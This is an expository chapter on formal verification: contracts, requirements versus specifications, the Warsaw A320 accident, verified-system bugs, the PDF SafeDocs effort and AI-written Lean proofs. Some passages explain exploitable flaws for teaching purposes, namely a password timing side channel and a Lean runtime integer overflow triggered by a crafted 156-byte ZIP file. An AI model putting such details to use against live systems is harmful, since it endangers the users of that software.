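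Some requirements compare several runs and cannot be expressed as a guarantee G, a set of acceptable single behaviours. Suppose a payroll service holds a secret bit, 0 or 1, and its public output must not reveal the bit. This requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. A service that always outputs 0 meets the requirement, and so does one that always outputs 1. To accept both services, G must contain both outputs for both values of the secret, but then it also accepts a service that outputs the secret itself.

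*Hyperproperties* are requirements on whole sets of runs. Contracts can be extended to cover them, and Narter and colleagues cite a 2025 theory of "hypercontracts" that defines refinement, composition and quotient mathematically. Their own software handles formulas about one run at a time.

People often want a system to do no worse than if it had done nothing. A dam controller, for example, shouldn't make flooding downstream worse than it would have been with the gates left alone. If h is the downstream water level and h₀ is the level under the same rain with the gates untouched, the requirement is □(h ≤ h₀). A gauge can measure h, but nobody can measure h₀, because that scenario never happened. It has to come from a *world model*, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. If the model predicts 3.4 metres and the gauge shows 3.1, the controller passes.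 But if that prediction is half a metre too high, the true h₀ was 2.9 and the controller made the flood worse.

Once a model runs alongside the system, h₀ is a variable that an ordinary contract can mention, so the model is the remaining difficulty. Somebody also has to decide what counts as doing nothing. This is fairly clear for a dam, but for a car at 100 kilometres an hour, neither braking nor holding the wheel still is obviously "nothing".

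A related difficulty in software is that a procedure may depend on what its callers do before and after the call. For example, a procedure that writes to a file needs the caller to have opened the file and to close it afterwards, but a precondition and postcondition describe only the moments just before and just after the call. Reiner Hähnle presented *context-aware trace contracts* for such cases at a 2025 seminar, which Chechik, Kang and colleagues document in *Specification Engineering*. These contracts specify what should happen before the call, what the procedure itself does, and what should happen after it returns.

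### Circular assumptions

Many distance sensors don't work at very short range. Suppose the robot's sensor also assumes that d never falls below 1. The sensor then relies on the controller to keep the robot away from the wall, and the controller relies on the sensor for accurate readings. Abadi and Lamport explain in *Composing Specifications* that this mutual dependence makes rules for combining proofs subtle, because each contract applies only while the component's surroundings, which include the other components, meet its assumption.

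When two components each assume the other's guarantee, both can satisfy their contracts without either guarantee holding. Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* (2003) gives a short counterexample. Two components do nothing, and each both assumes and guarantees that the light is green. Each satisfies its contract trivially, but nothing makes the light green.

The argument for the robot avoids circularity because each step relies only on earlier ones. The robot starts at least 1.5 metres from the wall, so its first reading is accurate. Its first move therefore leaves it at least 1.5 metres away, which makes the second reading accurate, and so on.

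The definition of satisfaction at the start of this section is too weak for this argument because it applies the assumption to the whole run. A controller could ram the wall on its first move, which would take the sensor below its minimum range and spoil later readings. The controller's assumption would then be false, so the contract would permit the crash. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) corrects this flaw in their earlier method by requiring the guarantee to stay true for at least one step longer than the assumption, which rules out the crash.

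This repair works for requirements that a finite run can violate, such as keeping a distance, but not for requirements to respond eventually. Suppose two people at a doorway each have a contract to go through eventually if the other does. If both wait forever, neither has broken their contract. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) avoids the problem by constructing contracts in which eventual goals never depend on each other circularly. It also cites a rule by McMillan that allows circular reasoning about such goals.

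### Interactions that the contracts leave out

Composition covers only the variables in the contracts. Suppose two programs must each respond within 10 milliseconds, and each needs 6 milliseconds of processor time. Each meets its deadline on its own processor, but if someone later puts them on the same one, together they need 12 milliseconds of processor time in every 10. If the contracts had listed processor time, composing them would have shown that no environment could satisfy both. If the designers left it out because each program had its own processor, both proofs still appear valid.

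Ledinot (2021), in *CPS Engineering*, describes this on a larger scale, as companies move control software from dedicated computers to shared ones. Traditional designs used physically separate backups, and sharing creates more points where a single failure can bring down the whole system. Ledinot, who works at the engineering company Thales, considers overlooked interactions about as serious as component failures. Engineers can list every shared resource in the contracts, but this assumes they know them all.

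Sometimes the components are so entangled that no simple interface exists. A well-known case is Ben-Ari's algorithm for reclaiming a program's unused memory while the program keeps running. *The Complexity of Interference* (2026) recounts that several researchers, including Ben-Ari, published flawed proofs of it. Two later proofs, in a paper with 55 lemmas, treat the system as a whole. The 2026 paper instead reasons about each component separately, using a general property that holds for every possible value of a variable private to the other component. Its proofs hadn't yet been checked by machine, and the method depends on somebody finding such a property.

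### Behaviour that belongs to no single component

In a loop of components, a disturbance can grow even if every component is well behaved. Suppose two generators react to each other's swings, with these contracts:

- The next swing of generator 1 is at most 2 × (the swing of generator 2) + 1.
- The next swing of generator 2 is at most 0.4 × (the swing of generator 1) + 1.

If the swings start below 15 and 7, they stay there, since 2 × 7 + 1 = 15 and 0.4 × 15 + 1 = 7. If 0.4 is replaced by 0.6, limits a and b are safe only if 2b + 1 is at most a and 0.6a + 1 is at most b. Together these require 1.2a + 3 ≤ a, which is impossible for any positive a. After this small change, the contracts no longer imply any limit on the swings.

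If the product of the two factors is below 1, disturbances die out as they go round the loop. Control engineers call this *small-gain* reasoning. The product is 0.8 in one case and 1.2 in the other. According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), most methods for combining certificates in large networks, such as power grids, rest on this idea or on a related one about energy. These methods need precise knowledge of how the network behaves, which the survey says is often unavailable.

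One common certificate of stability is a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity like energy that is zero at the desired steady state, positive elsewhere, and falls as the system settles. Finding one proves stability without solving the system's equations. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives a general rule for components wired together in any pattern. The components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply each component's own assumption. Stability carries over to the whole system only if disturbances from a component's neighbours don't cancel all of the decrease in its Lyapunov function. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves practical tools and general temporal properties to future work.

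*Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) proves that separate certificates, such as one for stability and one that keeps the system out of unsafe states, combine into a single one. The theorem extends to any number of systems but assumes that someone has already found the separate certificates. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) verifies safety from data and assumes that the components are monotone, meaning roughly that a larger input never leads to a smaller state. This is true of a water tank but not of many machines.

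### Components without a specification

Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, was pessimistic about the whole approach. He wrote that despite intensive research, nobody had found a practical, automatic way to infer a system's properties from those of its components. He also argued that learned components can't be verified, because nobody builds them from requirements that state, for example, how a dog looks different from a cat.

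His point about the effort involved is now only partly true. Narter and colleagues' software combines temporal contracts automatically, but it accepts only a restricted kind of formula. In one set of tests, hiding two internal variables took 0.06 seconds, hiding six took 27 seconds, and hiding eight took more than ten minutes. The software's answers are safe but often stricter or vaguer than necessary. On small random problems, the assumptions were exact in about 35% of cases and the guarantees in about 79%.

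A missing contract can sometimes be inferred from the components around it. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) searches for a "bridge formula" that one component guarantees and that is enough for the other to assume. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) uses the quotient to work out what a system should require when it delegates a task. Both methods start from a property that the whole system should have.

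Ekaterina Komendantskaya argued at the 2025 seminar that the missing specification for a learned component is often available in the rest of the system. Engineers may not be able to define what an obstacle looks like, but they know the distance at which a car must brake, or the dose at which a drug becomes dangerous. This is a good answer to Sifakis where such a number exists. At the same seminar, Michael Whalen of Amazon Web Services, perhaps the world's largest user of automated reasoning, described a harder case, the "grand challenge" of writing specifications that span many small services and prove something customers care about. In that case, the property that the whole system should satisfy is itself missing, and neither a quotient nor a bridge formula can supply it.

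Even a good inferred contract can be hard to check. If a neural network with a camera replaced the robot's sensor, the quotient would still require r to be within 0.5 of d. But d is a distance in the warehouse, and the network receives only an image. To prove that the network meets the contract, a verifier would need a mathematical description of which images the camera can produce at each distance.

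## Requirements on the world and specifications of the machine

The owner of the warehouse robot cares about d, its true distance from the wall, but the controller has access only to the reading r. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two software researchers, worked out a general account of this gap in the 1990s. Basic issues such as control had puzzled them, Zave recalls, and they felt that they had to understand these before they could write useful specifications. Their scheme has three parts:

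- R is the *requirement*, a condition that people want to be true in the world, whether or not the machine can observe it.
- S is the *specification* of the machine. It may mention only events and states that the machine shares with the world, such as sensor signals coming in and motor commands going out.
- W is the *domain knowledge*, which describes how the world behaves whatever the machine does. It consists of *environment assumptions*, statements on which a proof depends and which the proof does not establish.

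The aim is to show that

W, S ⊢ R

where ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left by logic alone. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E instead of W and illustrates the scheme with a lift. R is that the lift stops level with the floor where someone called it. The controller can't observe the lift's position directly, so S tells it to start the motor upwards and to switch it off when the sensor at that floor comes on. W supplies the rest. The sensor comes on when the lift is 8.25 inches below the floor, and after the motor stops, the lift rises another 8 inches. It therefore halts a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

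Suppose the brake wears and the lift rises 14 inches after the motor stops. It halts almost 6 inches above the floor, and someone trips on the way out. The controller did what S requires, and a proof that its code meets S is still valid, but R is false because W is false.

The scheme also shows when no program can meet a requirement. Jackson considers a requirement to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift has no sensor to detect which passenger pressed which button, so no S is strong enough, and the engineers would have to change the lift itself.

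The statements in W differ greatly in reliability. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* separates laws of nature from hypotheses, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°, and from expectations about people, such as that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. All these statements must be consistent with each other and with S, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. W must also describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, which Jackson considers very hard to predict for traffic and human habits.

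Most formal verification proves only that a program, running on a particular computer, meets its specification S. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) treats showing that S and the assumptions about the world, W, together imply the requirements R as a second check, which engineers usually do by hand if they do it at all. A machine could check both steps if somebody wrote everything down precisely. Validation would still be needed to establish whether W is true and R is what people want.

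At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The light showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson blames the lack of a *designation*, an informal rule for recognizing in the world what a formal term refers to. If someone had written down what "valve shut" meant, it would have been harder to mistake the state of the current for the state of the valve.

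### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. A pilot and a passenger died. Textbooks on requirements often cite the accident because the braking system depended on indirect signs that the plane was on the ground.

One requirement is that reverse thrust, which directs engine power forwards to slow the plane, should be available whenever the plane is moving on the runway and never in the air. In 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died.

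The official account is Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). It gives these conditions for the three braking devices:

| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift | Both main landing legs carry at least 6,300 kg each, or the wheels on both turn faster than 72 knots |
| Reverse thrust | Both main landing legs carry at least 6,300 kg each |
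| Wheel brakes, in their normal mode | The wheels on both legs turn fast enough, compared with a speed that the brake computer calculates |

For reverse thrust, S is the condition in the table, and W has to include the statement that both legs carry this load if and only if the plane is on the runway. The "if" part failed in Warsaw, where the plane was on the runway for nine seconds before both legs carried the load. The "only if" part held.

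| Time | Distance along the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | The right leg touches down at 170 knots |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | The crew selects full reverse thrust, without effect |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | The left leg touches down |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | The spoilers are fully up |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Reverse thrust reaches its full level |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | The plane leaves the runway at 72 knots |

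Other crews had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Ladkin's *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that pilots who expect windshear often fly faster to have speed to spare, but if the loss of speed doesn't come, the wings keep lifting the plane over the runway. The pilot also tilted the plane to the right against a crosswind, so the right leg touched first. It bounced, and the crew wrongly concluded that both legs were on the runway. The two load thresholds together come to about a fifth of the plane's weight of almost 59 tonnes, but the wings were still carrying too much of that weight for the left leg to reach its threshold.

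The commission attributes the nine-second delay to the light, tilted touchdown, though retellings often blame the wet surface. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the false statement may have been "the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway", which fails when tyres slide on a film of water, but reverse thrust didn't depend on wheel speed. Water mattered mainly afterwards. The wheel brakes began to work only about four seconds after the left leg touched down, and the plane's deceleration fell by about 30% over the last 180 metres of runway. At least two links between the world and the machine were therefore unreliable, one about load and one about wheels.

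Without the delay, the plane might well have stopped on the runway. At the report's average deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second per second, it needed about 1,800 metres to stop from 170 knots. If all the brakes had worked from the first touchdown, it would have stopped roughly 200 metres before the end of the runway. This estimate is rough because the tyres may have gripped even less at the higher speed.

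The commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause. The crew landed too fast and too far along the runway, with a tailwind well above the limit of 10 knots, when they could still have climbed away for another attempt. The commission listed the design of the braking system as a factor that affected their actions, because they couldn't override its conditions. It recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. An override would change S, but it would also require a new statement in W, that pilots never use it in the air.

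A textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, states that the inquiry found the braking software had worked according to its specification. That wording isn't in the report, but the times it gives for the spoilers and reversers match the conditions it lists. A machine-checked proof that the software met those conditions would not have changed what happened that evening. Writing such conditions formally can still expose problems. When Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University formalized the flight manual's description of the brakes, he found it ambiguous and incomplete.

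### Proofs about models and proofs about machines

Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a gap like this affects every proof about a program that acts in the world. His example is a false alarm of October 1960, when American missile-warning radar in Greenland reported a Soviet attack. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which its designers hadn't allowed for. His argument can be set out in five steps:

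1. A computer system that acts in the world works from a model, which picks out some objects and properties and ignores others.
2. Every model leaves things out, since a description that left nothing out would be as unmanageable as the world itself.
3. The specification and the program both use the terms of the model, so a proof that they agree doesn't cover anything the model omits.
4. The system's actions take effect in the actual world, including the parts that the model omits.
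5. Therefore a proof that a program meets its specification can't establish that the system will do what people want.

On this view, "correct" is a misleading word for what such a proof establishes, which is that two descriptions are consistent with each other.

James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) is about the computer rather than its surroundings:

1. "Program" can mean a text with rules for interpreting it, or something that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way.
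2. In the first sense, the rules define what each instruction does, so a proof about the program can be conclusive.
3. In the second sense, the proof also needs the premise that a particular chip follows those rules. This is a claim about cause and effect in a physical object, and only observation can support it.
4. A proof can't make its conclusion certain if one of its premises is uncertain.
5. Therefore no proof can guarantee how a physical machine will perform.

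In Jackson and Zave's terms, Fetzer doubts the step from the program and the computer to S, and Smith doubts W.

Ten computer scientists wrote to *Communications of the ACM*, which had published Fetzer's article, and called the article irresponsible and dangerous. They objected that no serious researcher made the claim he was attacking, since everyone in the field knew that proofs are about mathematical models. In 1989 the logician Jon Barwise agreed with Fetzer that people shouldn't confuse a model with the thing it models, but pointed out that all applied mathematics works on models and is useful anyway.

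Some people did overstate what verification had shown, contrary to the objection that nobody had. Avra Cohn had worked on proofs about Viper, a microprocessor developed for Britain's Ministry of Defence. In 1989 she warned that logic can be applied to descriptions of a chip but not to the chip itself or to what its designers intended. A company that sold Viper technology sued the ministry in 1991 over claims that the design had been proved correct, but the case never came to trial.

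Both arguments seem right, but they rule out only an unconditional guarantee. A proof can still establish that a machine will behave well if certain premises are true, and its value depends on those premises. Fetzer's argument is much less worrying in practice than Smith's because, as Jackson notes, engineers build computers carefully so that people can rely on the description in the manual. A keyboard's circuits, for example, leave no doubt about whether someone hit a key. Conditions outside the machine, such as the weather in Warsaw, aren't engineered to fit a description, and it may be unclear whether one car hit another.

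### Side channels

Even a computer has physical properties that its manual leaves out. A *side channel* is a physical effect of a computation, such as the time it takes or the power it uses, that reveals information the designers meant to keep secret.

Suppose a routine compares a guess with a stored password of eight lower-case letters. Someone proves its postcondition, that it returns "true" exactly when the two are equal. The routine compares letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer when the first letter is right. A stranger who can measure this needs at most 26 guesses per letter, or 208 in all, instead of up to 209 billion. The proof is valid, but the routine doesn't meet the requirement that strangers can't find the password. Adding time to the specification fixes this fault but doesn't cover the power the routine uses.

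The Spectre and Meltdown attacks of 2018 exploited timing in processors. The affected chips gave the results their manuals described, but calculations that a chip had started and abandoned left traces in its fast memory, which changed how long later reads took. The proofs that seL4 keeps programs from leaking information to each other also exclude timing. Proofs about software make a more basic assumption, that memory keeps its contents until a program changes them. Rowhammer, an effect that researchers described in 2014, breaks this assumption, because reading one row of memory cells often enough can change bits in the next row.

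### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

Two studies of verified software show where such gaps occur in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a defined sense. The team read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with software that duplicated network packets and interrupted writes to disk. They also checked each system for bugs found in the other two or in similar unverified systems.

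They worked for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. They found no errors in the protocols but found 16 bugs elsewhere.

| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
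| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once |
| The verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build program could report that any program had passed, even one that asserted "false" |

Every bug in the shim layer came from a mismatch between what the verified code assumed and what the code around it did, and nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang. For example, Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets, so a late copy of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's leading server crashed when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from verified code ran out of memory for its nested calls. The proof did not cover memory use, just as the contracts for two programs on one processor can omit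 processor time.

To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, the team changed seven lines of code and switched off the part that recognizes repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug, since they had never understood their consistency property to include "exactly once". In Chapar's simpler specification bug, a test asserted a condition that the program had already checked, so the assertion could never fail.

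IronFleet's build program could pass a faulty program when the prover crashed, because it stopped reading the verifier's output before the crash message. The team found this because incompatible libraries were crashing the prover, but a shortage of memory could also have crashed it. None of the critical tool bugs was in the part that does the reasoning.

The team also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found that 12 of the 555 bugs were in protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, since these systems have many more features and users. Three research prototypes are also a small sample. Still, finding no protocol bugs after eight months of looking is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. A verified part can lack a proved property only if the code has a bug and a second bug, in the specification or the tool, hides it.

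### The buffer overflow under lean-zip

Tests of lean-zip in 2026 similarly found no memory errors in the verified code and two faults outside it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the experimenter first removed all theorems and documentation so that the AI agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 testing programs for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand.

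The more serious fault was an integer overflow in Lean's runtime. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, computed as an unsigned 64-bit number. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest such number, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program starts reading the file into them, whatever the file's length. An attacker can trigger this with a 156-byte ZIP file whose contents have a listed size of 2⁶⁴ − 1. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to at least 11 April 2026, so it could affect any Lean program that reads files this way, even if the program itself had been proved correct.

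The other fault was in the archive reader, the part without a specification. If a tiny file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, the reader tried to allocate that much memory and the whole program stopped. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the size of the file.

### Wrong specifications, false assumptions and faulty tools

These failures fall into three groups.

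| Kind of failure | What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | The specification allows behaviour that people would reject, or is missing | IronFleet's repeated requests, Chapar's empty assertion, lean-zip's archive reader, the password check |
| False assumption | A statement about the world, the computer or the surrounding code is untrue | The Warsaw landing, Verdi's backups, Chapar's duplicate packets, Lean's runtime, Rowhammer |
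| Faulty tool | The tool accepts a proof that it should reject, or reports one that doesn't exist | IronFleet's build program, the Lean kernel flaw of July 2026 |

The first two groups overlap, because engineers can often respond to a false assumption by changing the specification, as the Warsaw commission suggested. But people find the two kinds of mistake in different ways. Fonseca and colleagues confirmed the gap in IronFleet's specification by reasoning alone, with a machine-checked proof that a counter could reach any value after a single request to add one, but nobody could have worked out from the braking rules alone that a plane may roll for nine seconds with too little weight on one leg.

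Faulty tools are probably the smallest worry of the three for ordinary proofs. According to the newsletter Computer Things, bugs in the prover are much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong. They are also the easiest to guard against. Lean (2026) lists several independently written kernels that can check the same proof, and any disagreement between them reveals a bug.

False assumptions account for 11 of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems. Engineers can test or prove assumptions about other software. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that detect 13 of the 16 bugs, and IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its shim layer. Assumptions about runways and drivers are harder to check, since nobody can prove them and tests cover only some circumstances.

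Van Lamsweerde recommends a more systematic search called *obstacle analysis*, in which engineers take each assumption and look for circumstances that would make it false. His example is a car that should release its handbrake when the driver wants to start. The controller releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, so the brake may release while the driver is waiting on a hill. The designers could use a separate button to release the brake instead.

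Someone still has to think of the air conditioning, which at first seems unrelated to the handbrake. The analysis also has to start from a requirement, which for a handbrake can be stated in one sentence.

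## Whether complex systems have a specification to write down

The requirement for a handbrake fits into one sentence, but nobody has written down in checkable form what a web browser should do. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that outside a few domains, nobody can write a precise and coherent specification at all.

The article uses a story about hostile aliens to separate difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. If the aliens demanded a verified version of the compiler GCC within a year, governments could hire enough mathematicians to produce it, because CompCert has already shown how to verify a compiler. Nobody has verified GCC because the benefit wouldn't justify the cost. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser, money wouldn't be enough, because nobody could tell the mathematicians what to prove.

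Galois's evidence comes largely from its own clients. When Galois asks for a specification, some produce two slides and others a 7,000-page requirements document. When the system behaves differently from the document, the client may reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. Writing a new specification with a client is slow because clients often haven't thought about the situations it has to cover. Galois attributes these problems to the fact that engineers can build a system without ever having a complete top-down view of it. This is one company's experience, not a survey, but people who approach a verification company probably care more about specifications than most.

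### Five marks of a specifiable system

Galois lists five characteristics that the most useful formal specifications tend to have:

- **Mathematically clean:** a fairly simple set of mathematical notions is enough to write it.
- **Easy to reason about:** people or tools can study the specification instead of the system.
- **Encapsulated:** the system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there.
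- **Broadly agreed:** designers and users accept that the system should match it.
- **Stable:** it changes little when the system changes.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels meet these criteria, and they are also the best-known successes of formal verification. A browser and a hospital triage service, which decides how urgently each arriving patient needs a doctor, meet them much less well.

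| Mark | Compiler | Web browser | Hospital triage service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The compiled program must behave as the source program does | Possible for arithmetic in a script, but not for "the page looks right" | The result can be a number from 1 to 5, but the evidence includes "looks unwell" |
| Easy to reason about | Programmers can think about the source and ignore the machine code | Each feature may be simple, but thousands of them interact | Each patient's wait depends on everyone else's condition |
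| Encapsulated | Text goes in and machine code comes out | Extensions, fonts and the operating system all affect the result | Patients get worse in the waiting room |
| Agreed | Mostly, through the language standard | Users and advertisers disagree about tracking | People disagree about how to weigh one urgent case against many long waits |
| Stable | A new optimization leaves it unchanged | New features arrive every few weeks | Epidemics and staff shortages change it |

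Hospitals have written triage rules that nurses use every day, but a nurse can depart from them when a patient is obviously sicker than the rules suggest. A formal specification would have to define when to depart from the rules.

Even compilers took a lot of work to specify. *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024), a talk by a scientist at Galois, mentions Cerberus, an accurate model of the C language that took several person-years of building, testing and discussion. Galois also acknowledges that compilers and kernels are easy to specify only with tools that took half a century to develop. The marks therefore depend partly on the tools available, and a system that fails them today may later meet them. Dodds ranks systems from easiest to hardest to specify: cryptographic algorithms, operating systems, document formats, nuclear reactors, browsers and conversational AI. So far, he knows of industrial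 examples only for the first two.

### The PDF case

PDF should be easy to specify, because it has a published standard, about 60 viewers and an enormous supply of examples. Programs that read it are parsers, which are on Galois's list of successes. DARPA's *SafeDocs* describes the US military research agency's programme to make such formats safe. Researchers were to work out the syntax that files actually use, including widespread violations of the standard, then find a simpler subset and build verified parsers for it. Galois worked on PDF for several years with the PDF Association, the industry body that coordinates the standard.

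For this work Galois created DaeDaLus, a language for describing data formats. Ordinary grammars can't describe PDF, because one part of a file may determine the structure of a later part, for example by giving the number of items that follow. A DaeDaLus definition can use values read earlier in the file. It determines whether any given file belongs to the format, and a tool turns it into a working parser. Galois' *Building DaeDaLus and ICARUS* reports that defining the surface syntax of PDF objects took only a few months, including the time spent designing the language.

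Writing the definition exposed gaps in the standard. An inline image is a small picture stored directly in a page's content and described by named entries. Each name may be written in full or abbreviated, as in Width or W. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* explains that the standard, about 1,000 pages of English, never defined what a viewer should do if an image has both forms with different values. The gap dated from the first version in 1993. The team noticed it when they tried to simplify their definition by treating a full name and its abbreviation as the same entry. They made a test file with eight images, six with conflicting entries, and prominent viewers displayed it in very different ways.

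The standard could reasonably have closed the gap in several ways, such as banning such files or letting the last value count. The PDF Association's working group decided that the abbreviation takes precedence. According to Galois, the least disruptive change is usually one that is simple to describe and that many existing programs already follow. In *Parsers*, a talk given for DARPA, Wallach (2025) counts more than 100 ambiguities that SafeDocs found in the standard.

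### Why most PDF files are hard to classify

Existing PDF files add to the problem caused by ambiguities in the standard's text. Galois reports that in a large collection, some files are clearly bad and some clearly follow the standard, but most are neither. Commercial pressure is one cause, because people blame the viewer when a PDF doesn't open, not the program that made the file. Every viewer therefore tries to repair mistakes, and each does it slightly differently.

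The standard itself encourages repairs. A PDF contains a table that gives the position of every object in the file. If the table is damaged, the standard allows a viewer to rebuild it by scanning the file, and two viewers that do this differently can produce different documents from the same file. *Robustness and strict=False*, from the documentation of the PDF library pypdf, compares the situation to a broken line of code that might be either a function definition or an assignment. The library lets programmers choose between rejecting a faulty file and guessing what it was supposed to mean.

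Some mistakes in PDF files came from Adobe, which invented the format. Early versions of its Acrobat software used the name PageDirection for an entry that should be called Direction, and the PDF Association (2020) got 190 hits for the wrong name when it searched existing files. A viewer that followed the standard strictly would ignore the misnamed entry.

In *caradoc*, Endignoux and Levillain (2017) give some idea of how many files are affected. They downloaded 10,000 PDFs through random web searches and ran a strict checker on them before and after "normalization", which rewrites a file in a simpler form and corrects common errors.

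| Check | Files passing as they were | Files passing after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| The checker can read the structure | 1,465 | 9,829 |
| Every object has the right type of content | 548 | 2,105 |
| All checks | 457 | 1,891 |

These figures overstate the problem. The strict checker rejects some legitimate but complicated features, including encryption. After normalization, only 1,575 files produced a definite type error. Many of the other failures were files the tool could only partly check because it didn't yet cover every type of object in the standard, partly due to the standard's ambiguous wording.

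PDF files that break the format's rules may still display properly. Menon and Woods (2023), in *Corpus-wide Analysis of Parser Behaviors via a Format Analysis Workbench*, compared how two programs displayed 10,000 PDFs. Their tool flagged significant visual differences in 422, mostly because of fonts with incorrect labels. That rate, about 4%, is high for a format meant to look the same everywhere, but it also means that people can use PDF every day without a complete specification.

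### What SafeDocs achieved

By its own account, Galois ended the project with a formal definition of PDF that neither described existing viewers nor settled what they should do. No definition could have matched all the viewers, because they contradict one another. For an image with two widths, a definition that allowed every viewer's result would permit the disagreement that a standard should prevent, and one that chose a single width would be wrong about some viewers.

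Galois also could not settle the question alone, because a definition has authority only if the people who make and use viewers accept it. Those people have huge numbers of old files that a strict definition would reject. For many of these files, nobody has decided which behaviour is correct, so there is no way to tell whether a specification is sound or complete.

DARPA's verdict was much more positive. The programme's hypothesis was that formal methods are effective for defining complex, widely used formats and reading them safely, and Wallach concludes that the "Hypothesis was met". He reports that tests of the latest DaeDaLus parsers on billions of documents found no errors. The two verdicts are mostly about different questions, because a parser can be safe from attack even if it disagrees with other viewers about how wide a picture is.

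The inline images also suggest that Galois's claim is too strong. The engineers couldn't have discovered the correct answer, because none existed until the working group chose one. People may therefore be able to create a missing specification, one decision at a time, if there is a body whose decisions they accept. PDF has such a body, though many files are still unclear, and a browser's users and advertisers have none that could settle their disagreement about tracking.

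### The argument from cheap proofs

Galois combines these observations with a prediction about AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. Once engineers have a good specification, verifying the system is only expensive.
2. AI is removing the expense.
3. Most systems have no good specification.
4. Therefore people will soon verify every compiler and microkernel, and then get stuck.

The first premise, which Galois calls a hypothesis, isn't always true. The formula for local robustness fits on one line, yet checking it for a large neural network may take far too long. The premise is more plausible for ordinary software, although the effort is hard to predict. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* describes proofs about a cryptographic library at Amazon Web Services. Proving the code for any key size seemed almost identical to proving it for a fixed set of sizes, but it took nearly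 as much additional work as the first proof.

The second premise now has strong support. In August 2026 Claude produced the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, and mathematicians expected that translating his argument into a form a computer could check would take years. A community project led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been working on the translation since 2024. Anthropic reports that Claude needed 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel, choosing their next tasks from a shared map of the dependencies between theorems. Earlier attempts without this map had failed because the copies lost track of the project.

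But the theorem was about as easy to specify as anything can be. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number n greater than 2. Fermat wrote this down around 1637, and mathematicians have agreed on what it means ever since. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean that people wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the goal. A program then confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

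With that line fixed, Claude could write all the other statements. Copies of Claude checked one another's statements before trying to prove them and caught several that were false. Any false statement they missed would have had no proof, and an irrelevant one wouldn't have helped to reach the goal. A browser specification has no such goal to test its clauses against. If a clause describes a page layout that nobody wants, a program can still be proved to meet it.

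The PDF case supports the third premise, and the recent software proofs also fit the conclusion. When Claude verified 123 open-source libraries, the properties came from tests that people had already written. Galois doubts that AI can do the whole job of writing specifications ("Even Claude can't tell us what to want"), though it may well help people write them.

### Big specifications

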